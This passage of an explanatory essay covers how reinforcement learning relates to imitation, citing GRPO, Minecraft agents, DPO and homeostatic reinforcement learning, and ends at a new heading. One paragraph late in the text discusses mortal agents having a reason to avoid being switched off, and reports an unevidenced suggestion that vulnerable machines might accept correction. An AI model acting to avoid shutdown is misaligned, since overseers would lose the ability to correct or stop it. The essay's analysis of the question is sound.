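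Dividing by length introduces a bias. Take two wrong answers to the same question, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Both have the same negative weight, but after the division each token of the short answer is penalised ten times as much as each token of the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Samineni and colleagues argue that this way of assigning credit is the main reason responses grow during RL, whereas the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had attributed the growth to behaviour such as self-checking and backtracking. The bias doesn't rule out the latter explanation, since a model could write more for both reasons. Some later variants of GRPO remove the division.

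### Finding the first success

Learning from results requires some attempts to do better than others. If every attempt fails, the rewards are equal and there is nothing to learn from. Whether RL works can then depend on exploration, the search for actions that earn reward.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an OpenAI project on the video game Minecraft. Their agents used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and chose 20 actions a second. Even an agent already facing a tree must choose the attack action 60 times in a row to collect one log. If it attacked at random half the time, it would succeed about once in a billion billion tries.

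Videos of people playing offered a way to avoid the search, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. That is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's effect. The network inferred 90.6% of keypresses correctly on held-out recordings. The researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained an imitator on the labelled video. The imitator could chop trees and make planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, against 5.44 for the contractors.

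The researchers then used RL to train agents to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes skilled players over twenty. The agents earned some reward for each item they obtained along the way. How well they did depended heavily on the policy they started from.

| Start of RL | Final reward | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Almost none | Occasional sticks, never a reliable supply of logs |
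| Imitator of 70,000 hours of video | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| The same imitator, fine-tuned on videos of early play | 25 | Iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

Human players with the same goal obtained these last three items in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. The best agent therefore beat them at iron pickaxes and roughly matched them at diamonds, though it needed about 1.3 million episodes, or more than twenty years of continuous play. The random policy failed even though the same intermediate rewards were available to it, and it rarely earned even the first.

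Imitation also supplied skills that the agent couldn't use yet. The imitator never smelted iron, but its training videos included people doing so. Smelting brings no reward until the agent has a furnace and ore, and RL can erase the skill before then. Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the imitator's policy. Without it, the strongest starting policy stalled after 100,000 episodes and got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

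These results come from one game and one RL algorithm, and simpler controls would have made exploration easier. But Zhang and colleagues found something similar with language agents when they applied GRPO directly to raw pretrained models in a household simulation, a shopping site and a search task. Training was unstable, and these runs ended with worse performance than all those that began with supervised training.

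### Between copying and optimising

Many methods lie between pure imitation and pure optimisation. One is to imitate only the successes. Suppose the observer at the fork also records who reached the town. Of the 100 travellers, 35 arrived by A and 27 by B. A system that imitates only these 62 trips takes B with probability 27/62, or 0.44, and arrives 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the travellers as a whole.

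In the second round, the system makes its own trips and trains on those that arrive. It then takes B 58% of the time and arrives 73% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the arrival rate reaches 79% after the third round and almost 90% after the tenth. Every round uses the ordinary imitation loss, yet repeating the rounds leads to the same policy as RL.

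Some methods stop after one round. Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, trains a network to predict recorded actions from the history and the total reward that followed. A user then asks for a high total, and the network produces the actions that usually went with it. At the fork, this means imitating the travellers who arrived. More of them took A than B, because so many travellers took A and got lucky. The 67% is therefore the result of perfect learning, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't improve it.

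Conditioning on success differs from optimisation when luck affects the results. If A never reached the town and B always did, every successful trip would be along B, and conditioning on success would give the best policy. When luck has a large enough effect, conditioning can do worse than copying all the travellers. Suppose A gives three points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, while B always gives one. The travellers, still split 70 to 30, average 0.51 points. A system conditioned on getting three points takes A every time and averages 0.3.

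RL with a penalty for leaving the human distribution takes another intermediate position. It maximises

E[r(a)] − β · KL(π ‖ p),

where r(a) is the average reward for action a, p is the human policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best policy satisfies log(π(a)/p(a)) = r(a)/β + a constant, and so

π(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

At β = 0.2, A gets a weight of 0.7 × e^2.5 = 8.5 and B gets 0.3 × e^4.5 = 27.0. The system therefore takes B 76% of the time and arrives about 80% of the time. Always taking B would increase the reward, but it would increase the penalty by more. Swamy and colleagues use the special case where p gives every reply the same probability and β is 1, so the best policy is proportional to exp(r).

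| Method | Probability of B | Arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all travellers | 0.30 | 62% |
| Imitate the successful trips | 0.44 | 67% |
| Filter a second time, on the system's own trips | 0.58 | 73% |
| RL with a penalty, β = 0.2 | 0.76 | 80% |
| RL without a penalty | 1.00 | 90% |

A single round of filtering also fits the formula. It multiplies p(a) by the action's chance of success, as the penalised method would with β = 1 and the logarithm of that chance as the reward. Under both methods, if no traveller ever took some third road, p is zero for that road and stays zero after any multiplication, however good the road is. Unpenalised RL doesn't have this limit in principle, but in practice it would if it started from an imitator's policy, because it would never sample the road.

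If the travellers were sparing the farmer's crops, the penalty preserves some of that restraint, even though the score doesn't account for the crops. It would equally preserve a habit they had for no reason.

### Is RL on language models just filtered imitation?

Samineni and colleagues argue that the difference between imitation and learning from results nearly disappears in the way developers train language models to reason. They start from GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They drop the penalty for diverging from the reference model, citing work that found it had limited effect, and assume that no probability moves far enough to trigger clipping. All correct responses to a question then share one positive weight and all wrong responses share one negative weight, apart from GRPO's division by response length. Training therefore becomes supervised fine-tuning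 on the model's own correct answers, combined with the reverse on its wrong answers, which makes them less likely. They call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. They report that it performs about as well as GRPO on grade-school mathematics and on Countdown, a number puzzle, with several families of models.

They also question whether writing an answer is sequential decision-making at all. In a game, the world responds to each action. In this training setup, the state is only the text so far, and each action adds a token to it. Nothing else changes the text, so choosing a thousand tokens one after another is equivalent to choosing one response from a very large set and receiving a score.

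Samineni and colleagues' algebra is sound given its assumptions, but they apply the name "supervised fine-tuning" to a method that samples from the current model, checks the results and makes the failures less likely. A supervisor who only had recordings could do none of this. Similarly, in the fork example, each round of filtering one's own trips looks like imitation, yet repeating it still ends at 90%. The argument about the menu is also weaker when a model runs commands or searches the web during a rollout, because the replies then depend on something outside the model. Samineni and colleagues also infer that RL may only refine abilities that the pretrained model already had. Their derivation can't settle this, because it concerns the form of the update and not what the samples contain.

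Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show another link between RL and imitation in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. If p is the chance that a model solves a given problem, RL maximises the average of p over problems, whereas maximum likelihood, the principle behind the imitation loss, would maximise the average of log p. They prove that the gradient of log p is the average of ∇log π over successful attempts only, where π is the probability the model assigns to an attempt, so maximising the likelihood of being right means the model imitates its own successes.

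In code the change is tiny. Suppose one attempt in 16 succeeds. Without a baseline, standard RL adds up the gradients of the successes and divides by the number of attempts, 16. The new method divides by the number of successes, 1. At a single fork this only changes the size of the step, but across many problems it changes which ones matter. The expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

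shows how the two objectives are related. Expected reward corresponds to the first term alone, and more attempts per problem allow the method to include more terms. The next table gives the weight that each objective places on a small improvement in p, with 16 terms for the new method.

| Current chance of success | Standard RL | GRPO | New method, 16 terms | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
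| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and as a side effect it places as much weight on problems the model almost always solves as on those it almost never solves. This weighting is hard to justify as a goal.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares the two kinds of learning on the same image-recognition task. One network learned from the correct label of each picture, while others guessed a label and learned only whether the guess was right. With standard RL, a network that started with few correct guesses made no real progress even with 1,024 guesses per picture. With the new weighting and enough guesses, it closely followed the network that saw the labels. Much of the apparent weakness of learning from reward here came from the standard RL objective, though the network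 still needed many guesses to get the information that a single label provides.

The gains carried over to tasks with no labels to imitate. In a maze task, the new method with 4 rollouts per maze did better than a standard policy-gradient method with 128. On language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks and kept more variety in the answers. When a perfect checker could pick out the correct answer, the models needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than those trained with GRPO. The comparison covers only right-or-wrong rewards and fairly small models. On a small fixed dataset of school mathematics, the method was slower at first and overtook the others only after about 30 passes through the data.

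### Why sample at all?

If objectives and update rules overlap this much, the value of RL might come from training on the system's own samples. Swamy and colleagues test this idea for training on human preferences. Developers can train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, for instance with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The classic method instead fits a reward model to the same pairs and uses it to score new replies from the model being trained. It is puzzling that these new samples help, because the classic method adds no human judgements and fitting the reward model can only lose information from the pairs.

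Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, chiefly that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of preferences and that training finds the exact optimum. Their experiments then contradict the theorem. They trained models to summarise posts, using the same data, the same starting model and the same DPO loss for both routes. In the online route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and training used the best and the worst. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates for a model with 1.4 billion parameters:

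| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% |
| Then DPO on the human pairs | 49.7% |
| Then DPO, two passes | 52.2% |
| Then online DPO instead | 56.1% |
| DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% |

The evidence counts against several explanations for the gap. Extra training steps can't account for it, because two passes over the human pairs still did worse. It also doesn't seem to arise simply because redundant samples make optimisation easier, since nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online stage barely helped. The gap also remained when the set of training replies was narrower.

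The remaining explanation is that judging can be simpler than doing. In a maze, a few successful routes may be enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing walls, whereas a policy needs the right direction in every cell. Swamy and colleagues propose that training finds a simple judge from limited data, and that RL then searches only the policies that are best according to some simple judge. Direct training searches all policies and needs more data to find a good one.

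They tested this by removing the difference in difficulty. When summaries were only two words long, the online route gained at most about one percentage point. When the score was word overlap with a particular human summary, so that judging required knowing the answer, it gained nothing. Both results fit the prediction. A reward model much smaller than the language model also worked nearly as well as one of equal size. However, the evidence comes from one type of task and small models, and the researchers say they failed to refute the hypothesis.

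The argument that sampling creates no information applies only when the score comes from the human data. If the model runs a program and a test fails, the result can contain information that was in neither the training text nor the model. How much information a rollout adds is a separate question.

### Learning from consequences without a score

A system can also learn from the results of its actions when nobody scores them. Zhang and colleagues call this "early experience". Their method starts from an expert's recorded steps. At each step, the agent proposes several alternatives to the expert's action, carries them out, and records what happens next. The flight-booking agent now sees the error message that an invalid date produces.

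The researchers tried two ways of using these records. In the first, implicit world modelling, the agent learns to predict the next state from the current state and the action. It then trains on the expert's actions as usual, with the same parameters. In the second, self-reflection, the agent is given the results of the expert's action and of an alternative, and explains why the expert's choice was better. It then learns to produce that explanation followed by the expert's action. In a shopping task, for example, the explanation might be that a red shirt exceeds the stated budget.

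Both methods use the imitation loss throughout, and both beat imitation of the expert alone on all eight benchmarks with all three main models. The gains ranged from 0.6 to 18.4 percentage points. These are some of the success rates for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
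| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

World modelling helped most where the environment was predictable, and self-reflection helped most where the task had many constraints. The gains also held in unfamiliar settings. On household tasks outside the training distribution, imitation dropped to 63.3% while world modelling reached 78.1%. On the shopping task, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation of the full set.

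A control suggests that seeing the consequences mattered. When the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, training on those reasons lowered its shopping score from 47.3% to 25.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to made-up facts in the explanations. World modelling helped in their study, but the developers of NVIDIA's models found that learning to predict tool replies hurt later results. The two projects differ in scale and in when the prediction takes place, so the benefit may depend on how developers arrange the stages.

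Without a score, however, neither method can show that the expert was wrong. Suppose the expert takes road A, and the agent tries B and arrives sooner. In self-reflection, the agent must still explain why A was better. Zhang and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they increased the number of alternatives per step. Some alternatives also led to success, which made the contrast with the expert less clear, and self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives.

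Adding a reward afterwards removes that restriction, and early experience prepared models well for it. On the shopping, household and search tasks, the researchers ran GRPO with identical settings on models trained with early experience and models trained only by imitation. The models with early experience finished ahead. Their lead grew during RL on the household tasks and shrank in some other cases, but it never reversed.

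## Learning in the service of bodily needs

At the fork, arriving in the town was always worth one point to every traveller, but the value of a drink depends on how thirsty the traveller is. Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a theory of how an animal could compute rewards from its bodily needs and learn from those rewards. Keramati and Gutkin proposed it in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) to join two older bodies of theory. Standard RL explains how an animal learns to get rewards but takes the rewards as given. Older models of homeostasis explain why a hungry animal wants to eat but assume it already knows how to get food.

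### Reward as a fall in drive

Each internal variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a preferred value called its set-point. The drive is the distance of the whole internal state from the set-points:

D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

Here hᵢ is the present value of variable i, h*ᵢ is its set-point, and n and m are constants that shape the curve. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it brings:

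r = D(t) − D(t+1).

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its deviation. The table below shows how much two units of food are then worth to an animal that needs only food.

| Deficit before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

If the drive were the plain deviation instead of its square, the meal would be worth 2 to both a starving animal and a slightly hungry one. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m > 1 in their fuller 2014 treatment, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, and show that this condition yields several familiar features of animal behaviour.

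Larger meals are worth more, up to the set-point, but each extra unit adds less. At a deficit of 6, two units are worth 20 and four are worth 32. An animal offered a choice between two units for certain and an even chance of four or nothing should take the certain meal, since the gamble averages 16. This risk aversion follows from the diminishing value of extra food, without any separate assumption about risk. Other needs also reduce the value of a meal. If the animal also has a thirst deficit of 6, two units of food lower the drive from √(6⁴ + 6⁴) = 50.9 to √(4⁴ + 6⁴) = 39.4, so the meal is worth 11.5 instead of 20. Experimenters have found that rats work harder for food when they are hungrier or when the portion is larger, and that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

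### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

The central result of the theory is that an animal which maximises these rewards also keeps its internal state as close to the set-points as it can. The proof needs a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count for γ^t of its full value. The total discounted reward is

Σ γ^t · [D(t) − D(t+1)].

Taking the first term out of Σ γ^t · D(t) leaves D(0) + γ · Σ γ^t · D(t+1). Subtracting Σ γ^t · D(t+1) then gives

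total reward = D(0) − (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · D(t+1).

The animal can't change D(0), the drive it starts with, and 1 − γ is positive, so the only way to increase the total reward is to reduce the discounted sum of future drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set-point. The formula also holds for endless paths if the drive stays bounded. If a path stops after T steps away from the set-point, the formula has an extra term, −γ^T · D(T).

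The result fails without discounting. Suppose one animal goes from a deficit of 6 to 0 and stays there for two more steps, while another goes from 6 to 10, stays at 10 for a step, and then reaches 0. Each receives an undiscounted total of 36, because the reward for the second animal's final meal offsets the penalty for letting its deficit grow. With γ = 0.9, the first still gets 36 but the second gets only 17. Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason for animals to prefer early rewards to late ones. An animal that didn't discount could let its condition become dangerous as long as it recovered in the end.

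Rearranging the reward shows how it relates to ordinary RL:

D(t) − D(t+1) = [D(t) − γ · D(t+1)] − (1 − γ) · D(t+1).

The discounted values of the bracket add up to D(0) over a whole path, whatever the agent does, so the bracket can't change which policy is best. Researchers call such a term reward shaping, and they add it to tell an agent sooner whether an action helped. The remaining term is a plain penalty for being away from the set-point. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the field, also notes the connection to reward shaping. This connection probably explains why the difference in drive performed best when *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, 2021) compared several definitions of reward from earlier work.

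### What the model explains about animals

Older homeostatic theories had trouble explaining why animals act before anything is wrong with them. In a 1980 experiment, Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and always presented a distinctive cue beforehand. The fall in temperature was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the rats got the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

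A rule that corrects temperature only after it has fallen can't produce this response. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could either start warming when the cue appeared or do nothing. Warming early increases the drive slightly but prevents a larger deviation after the injection, so the agent learned to warm early. When they removed the simulated injection, the agent's temperature overshot, as the rats' had.

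Another experiment separated the taste of water from its effects on the body. McFarland trained thirsty birds to peck a green key for water, then disconnected that key and offered a yellow one. For some birds, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth. They quickly learned to use it and stopped once they had drunk enough. For others, it delivered the same amount directly into the stomach, and they never learned to use it, although the water would have relieved their thirst.

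Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain can't wait for digestion, so it estimates the effect of food or water from taste and other sensations in the mouth. The reward depends on this estimate, while the body's condition depends on what it actually takes in. This would explain why water that bypasses the mouth isn't rewarding and why saccharin is, since its sweetness leads to an estimate of calories that never arrive. Without this explanation, both findings look like evidence against reward as a fall in drive. The explanation fits, but it weakens the central result, which holds only when the estimates are right on average.

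The reviewers of the 2014 paper, whose comments the journal eLife published, raised the broader objection that people and many animals do things that damage their internal balance, such as overeating and taking drugs. Keramati and Gutkin respond by adding a bonus T to the reward for very palatable food, whatever the animal's need. When the drive is a squared deviation and each portion contains K units, this has the same effect as raising the set-point by T/2K. With K = 2 and T = 8, a full animal gets a reward of −4 + 8 = 4 from another portion and settles two units above its original set-point. The bonus describes overeating precisely, but the need to stay alive doesn't explain the bonus, which the researchers added because reward based on need alone predicted the wrong behaviour.

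An agent must also learn about fatal states without entering them. In a simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set-point and could move one unit up or down at each step. In a million steps it never got more than 40 units away, because a long run of moves in the wrong direction was unlikely and each such move was punished. This protection works only when danger is many small steps away. It wouldn't save an animal from a mushroom that kills in one bite, which may be why some aversions are inborn.

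Even within the model, an animal's behaviour may not follow its needs immediately. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour, in which an animal uses what it knows about outcomes, from habits, which experience strengthens without the animal storing what the outcome was. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a change in need scales the values of all habitual actions together, so that if the drive doubles, those values double too. A hungrier rat would then press more vigorously on a lever that has always given water, even though water does not relieve hunger. This adjustment is exactly right only when all needs have grown in the same proportion.

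Keramati and Gutkin list other limits. The theory covers only rewards with a known regulatory system, so it doesn't explain why animals seek company or novelty. Parents also sacrifice their own physical condition for their young, which suggests that stability is a means to reproduction and sometimes gives way to it. Some of the theory's predictions go beyond the data it was built to fit. For example, if each lever press suddenly delivers a smaller dose, an animal should press in a short burst before settling into a new rate, whereas older models predict an immediate change from one steady rate to another.

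### Active inference

Active inference, a theory associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, accounts for much of the same behaviour without a separate reward. It starts from the fact that living organisms occupy only a small part of the range of states they could be in. A human body, for example, is nearly always close to 37°C. If p(H) is the probability of finding an organism of a certain kind in state H, the surprise of that state is −ln p(H). A less probable state has higher surprise, whether or not the organism feels anything.

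Keramati and Gutkin point out that surprise becomes the same as drive if

p(H) ∝ e^(−D(H)),

because taking the negative logarithm gives D(H) plus a constant. With the squared drive, p is a bell curve centred on the set-point. A deficit of 1 is then 37% as probable as no deficit, and a deficit of 2 is less than 2% as probable. A need in one theory corresponds to an improbable state in the other.

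An organism generally can't compute the surprise of its sensations, because it would have to consider everything that might have caused them. The theory therefore has it keep a provisional estimate q of the causes and reduce a quantity called free energy. For a sensation o, this is

F = −ln p(o) + KL(q ‖ p(causes | o)).

The second term measures how far the estimate is from the best possible inference. Perception reduces this term by improving the estimate, while action reduces the first term by changing the sensation. Someone who feels cold can correctly conclude that they are in a cold room, but the sensation remains just as improbable for a body that is normally warm. Putting on a coat replaces the cold with warmth, which is a probable sensation for that body.

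A common objection is that an agent that only avoided surprise would find a dark, silent room and stay there. The usual reply is that it would soon get hungry, and hunger is improbable for an organism whose model includes being fed. The reply works because the model already contains the equivalent of a set-point. Advocates also give the agent a reason to explore. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) describe organisms as estimating how much they would learn from an action and seeking information even when it meets no immediate need.

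The two theories still differ in how they explain learning. Keramati and Gutkin's agent computes a reward and learns from it, so decades of conditioning experiments are relevant to their model. In active inference, the agent's expectations about its body guide action directly. The choice between the theories affects what an agent ends up doing less than it affects how its brain or program produces that behaviour.

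Robohub's *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* describes SMiRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards an agent for keeping its experience unsurprising. In one example, random weather keeps disturbing the agent, and building a house reduces the disturbance. SMiRL estimates what is normal from the agent's own earlier states, so its designers don't need to list set-points. But an agent that had become used to a harmful state would be rewarded for staying in it.

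### Acting first, language later

Active inference also supports a claim about the order in which organisms learn. *Generating meaning* (2024), by Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Friston, argues that an organism's model of the world develops to predict and control the sensory results of its own actions, starting with the regulation of its body. In people, on this account, language comes later and gets its meaning from that model. Pezzulo and colleagues extend the argument. AI developers mostly work in the reverse order, training a model on text and then attaching images and robot movements to what it has learned. For example, a child breaks things before learning the word "fragile", whereas a robot built on a language model has the word first and must then connect it to the cup in its gripper.

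The evidence comes mainly from neuroscience. When researchers held a nematode worm still and recorded 109 of its neurons, the neurons still went through the patterns of activity that match crawling forward, reversing and turning. The worm's simplest model seems to be of what its own body can do. In mammals, cells that track position in space show organised activity before the animal has explored anywhere, and movement then aligns this activity with the surroundings. The same brain regions later serve more abstract tasks. When rats held down a lever until a changing tone reached a target pitch, some of these cells responded to particular pitches as they would to particular places.

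These findings show that action comes early in animals. It is harder to test whether it must, because active and passive learners usually see different things. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to separate the effects of action from those of visual experience in *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior*. They used ten pairs of kittens. One kitten in each pair wore a harness and could walk around a striped drum. The other sat in a small gondola, which a system of bars moved around the drum whenever its partner moved, so both saw much the same things. The sessions lasted three hours a day, and the kittens spent the rest of their time in the dark.

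The kittens that had walked learned to put out a paw as they approached a surface, blinked at approaching objects, and avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over a drop. Their passive partners didn't do these things reliably, although their eyes could follow a moving object. But after two days of moving freely in the light, the passive kittens passed the tests too.

The result might reflect boredom or distress in the gondola rather than the lack of control. A 1970 experiment by Hein, Held and Gower is evidence against this. Each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being carried, and only the eye that had been open during walking could guide its movements. But Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens held still could learn to perceive depth if they had interesting moving objects to watch. Attention may therefore produce some of the learning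 that self-produced movement produced in the original experiment.

Even without these complications, the experiment has limited relevance to language models. The kittens needed to learn how their own movements related to what they saw, and the passive kittens had no data on that relation. Recordings that include actions can supply such data, as the labelled Minecraft videos did, and text also records actions and their results. The experiment gives a reason to expect trouble when a system has to control a body it has only watched, but not to conclude that passive learners can't understand the world.

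Pezzulo and colleagues are similarly cautious about AI. They accept that active and passive learning may lead to similar representations, at least of subjects such as space, and that many biological details may be accidents of evolution. They also grant that training on existing data is much easier to engineer. Their case is strongest as a description of animals, and it is unclear which parts of it a machine would need.

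### Artificial agents with needs

Researchers have built artificial agents that learn from homeostatic rewards. Yoshida used deep RL to extend the method from simple choices to continuous control of a simulated body. The agent had no reward for moving well, but it learned to move because it had to reach food to keep its internal variables near their set-points. Yoshida and colleagues describe later work from 2024 in which the agent also handled images and other sensory input, and learned whole-body movement as a side effect of regulating its internal state. They also report that the approach has worked on physical robots.

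More varied surroundings lead to more varied skills. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* used the survival game Crafter, where an agent motivated only by its bodily state learned to forage, collect water, fight and build shelters. It received no specific reward for fighting or building shelters. However, the game's designers had made enemies harmful and shelters protective, so the range of skills depended on the game as much as on the reward.

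Having several needs can also produce behaviour that looks like planning. In simulations described in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), agents used up several internal stores and had to travel to refill them. Where resources were sparse, they stocked up on one before setting out for another. Changing a set-point could make them switch suddenly to a different foraging pattern. Dulberg and others divided the task among sub-agents, each of which learned about a single need and competed with the rest to choose the next action. The divided agent coped better with complex environments than one that learned about all its needs together, a result that Yoshida and colleagues single out.

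In all these cases, the agent's needs are numbers in a program or readings from a robot. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio went further and proposed building robots from soft materials with many sensors, so that the machines could be damaged and could detect the damage. Whether such a robot kept working would then depend partly on how well it regulated its own condition, and they thought it might develop something like feelings.

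Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, with Damasio among them, turn this into a set of definitions for RL:

- An agent is sensitive to a state of the world if that state changes how its sensors, its policy or its limbs work. A simulated robot whose camera blurs when its energy runs low is sensitive in this way.
- An agent is mortal if it can enter states from which it can never act again. In most RL experiments, an agent that "dies" starts again in the next episode, so it isn't mortal in this sense.
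- An agent's empowerment is roughly how much its actions can affect its future. It is zero for a dead agent, because every action then leads to the same state.

They argue that a mortal agent would learn to keep its options open, which would require an accurate model of causes that carries over to new situations. It would also be wary of actions that are hard to undo, such as smashing a jar instead of opening it. They also argue that where agents depend on each other, each would have a reason to protect the others' ability to act, and hope that care for people could develop in this way instead of being imposed from outside.

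Christov-Moore and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and one of the results they cite raises doubts about the last step. In simulations where two agents both had to maintain homeostasis to survive, seeing a partner's condition alone didn't lead an agent to help. Agents helped only when the researchers included the partner's deviation from homeostasis in the agent's own drive. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States* (2024) describes an environment for studying such links, modelled on experiments on altruism in monkeys. Christov-Moore and colleagues read the result as showing that care follows when the boundary of the self expands. But the researchers built that expansion into the agent, since vulnerability alone didn't produce it, and they could instead have given the agent a drive that rose when its partner did well.

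Self-preservation is the more obvious consequence of mortality, because a machine that avoids states in which it can't act has a reason to avoid being switched off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk but reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world might be more dangerous. They also suggest, without offering evidence, that a vulnerable machine might accept correction because it shares people's priorities.

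### Is this a different kind of learning?

Yoshida and colleagues contrast the rewards that designers choose arbitrarily in standard RL with rewards that come from an agent's own body. But in artificial agents, designers also choose the set-points, the constants n and m, and which variables count as needs. They could choose these badly or for purposes unrelated to the agent. A data centre's cooling system could learn from the same formula, with the building's temperature as its internal variable.

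A reward that changes with hunger does not require a new theory either. Keramati and Gutkin suggest treating the internal state as part of the situation. The traveller's situation is then "at the fork with an empty flask" instead of "at the fork", and the reward is again a fixed function of the situation. As the earlier rearrangement showed, the best policy minimises an ordinary penalty for deviation. Standard algorithms can learn this policy, although more slowly because there are more situations. As a way of changing a policy, homeostatic RL is therefore a special case of RL.

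The best argument that there is still a difference concerns what happens when the targets are wrong. Suppose designers give a delivery robot a set-point of 5% battery charge. Training will teach it to stay near 5%, and it will score well until it runs out of charge on a steep hill. The set-point was wrong, even if the designers thought it was right. A chess program rewarded for losing will keep losing indefinitely. An animal's drives are tied to the variables that keep it alive, because ancestors with badly wrong set-points tended to die before reproducing.

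This dependence is a real relation between a system and the world, and no reward formula creates it. Most of the agents described above learned in simulations where running out of food ended an episode only because a programmer had written that rule. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that this is a matter of degree, and count even ordinary simulated RL agents as slightly embodied because events in the environment change their parameters. One way to rely less on the designers' choice is to derive the drive from survival. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes earlier work by Yoshida in which an agent maximises its probability of surviving several steps ahead. The set-points then follow from what keeps the agent alive, though in a simulation somebody still has to define survival.

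A second difference is that an agent sensing its own internal state still receives, after training, the information from which its reward was computed. A language model trained on mathematics problems doesn't receive the checker's verdict when somebody later asks it a question. Yoshida (2025) proposes that a network with a memory could use the agent's internal sensations to work out which actions currently lead to reward, and adapt without any change to its parameters. He tested the idea on a task in which the agent had to maintain homeostasis while the better of its options kept changing. Such an agent has an up-to-date measure of how well it is doing, which most trained models lack, and nobody has to supply it.

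### What a bounded objective changes

An agent with a set-point can have enough of something. At a deficit of 6, successive two-unit meals bring rewards of 20, 12 and 4, and a fourth brings −4, so the agent stops after three. An agent that gets two points for every meal never has a reason to stop. Having several needs with set-points also pushes an agent towards balance, because it gains more from reducing its largest deficit than from correcting a variable that is already close to its set-point.

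A limit on how much an agent wants to eat doesn't limit how much it will do to make sure it can eat. Suppose its needs are all met, but there is a 1% chance of a famine that would create a deficit of 20. The expected drive is 0.01 × 20² = 4, the same as from a constant deficit of 2. The agent can lower this by building a store that cuts the risk to 0.1%, then another that cuts it to 0.01%. The benefit shrinks each time but never reaches zero. A penalty for effort does set a limit, and the agents in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* had such a penalty for moving.

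A system can also be told to respect a set-point instead of being trained with one. *BioBlue* (2025), by Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose, tested this with language models on long-running text tasks that included keeping a quantity near a target. The models often began sensibly, but in longer runs some pushed the quantity up without limit, and when there were several objectives they sometimes pursued only one. They seemed to understand the instructions, since they had followed them for many steps. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the tasks were very simple, so the failure rates may not hold for current systems. But the results show that a model can describe a balancing task and begin it correctly without having a stable tendency to keep the balance.

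## How much of a present language model comes from each

A language model's abilities come from two kinds of training, imitation and reinforcement learning (RL). Researchers have tried to estimate each one's contribution by counting the information it supplies, comparing models before and after RL, and varying both stages together. Their estimates differ, partly because the methods measure different things.

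### The information in a token and in a score

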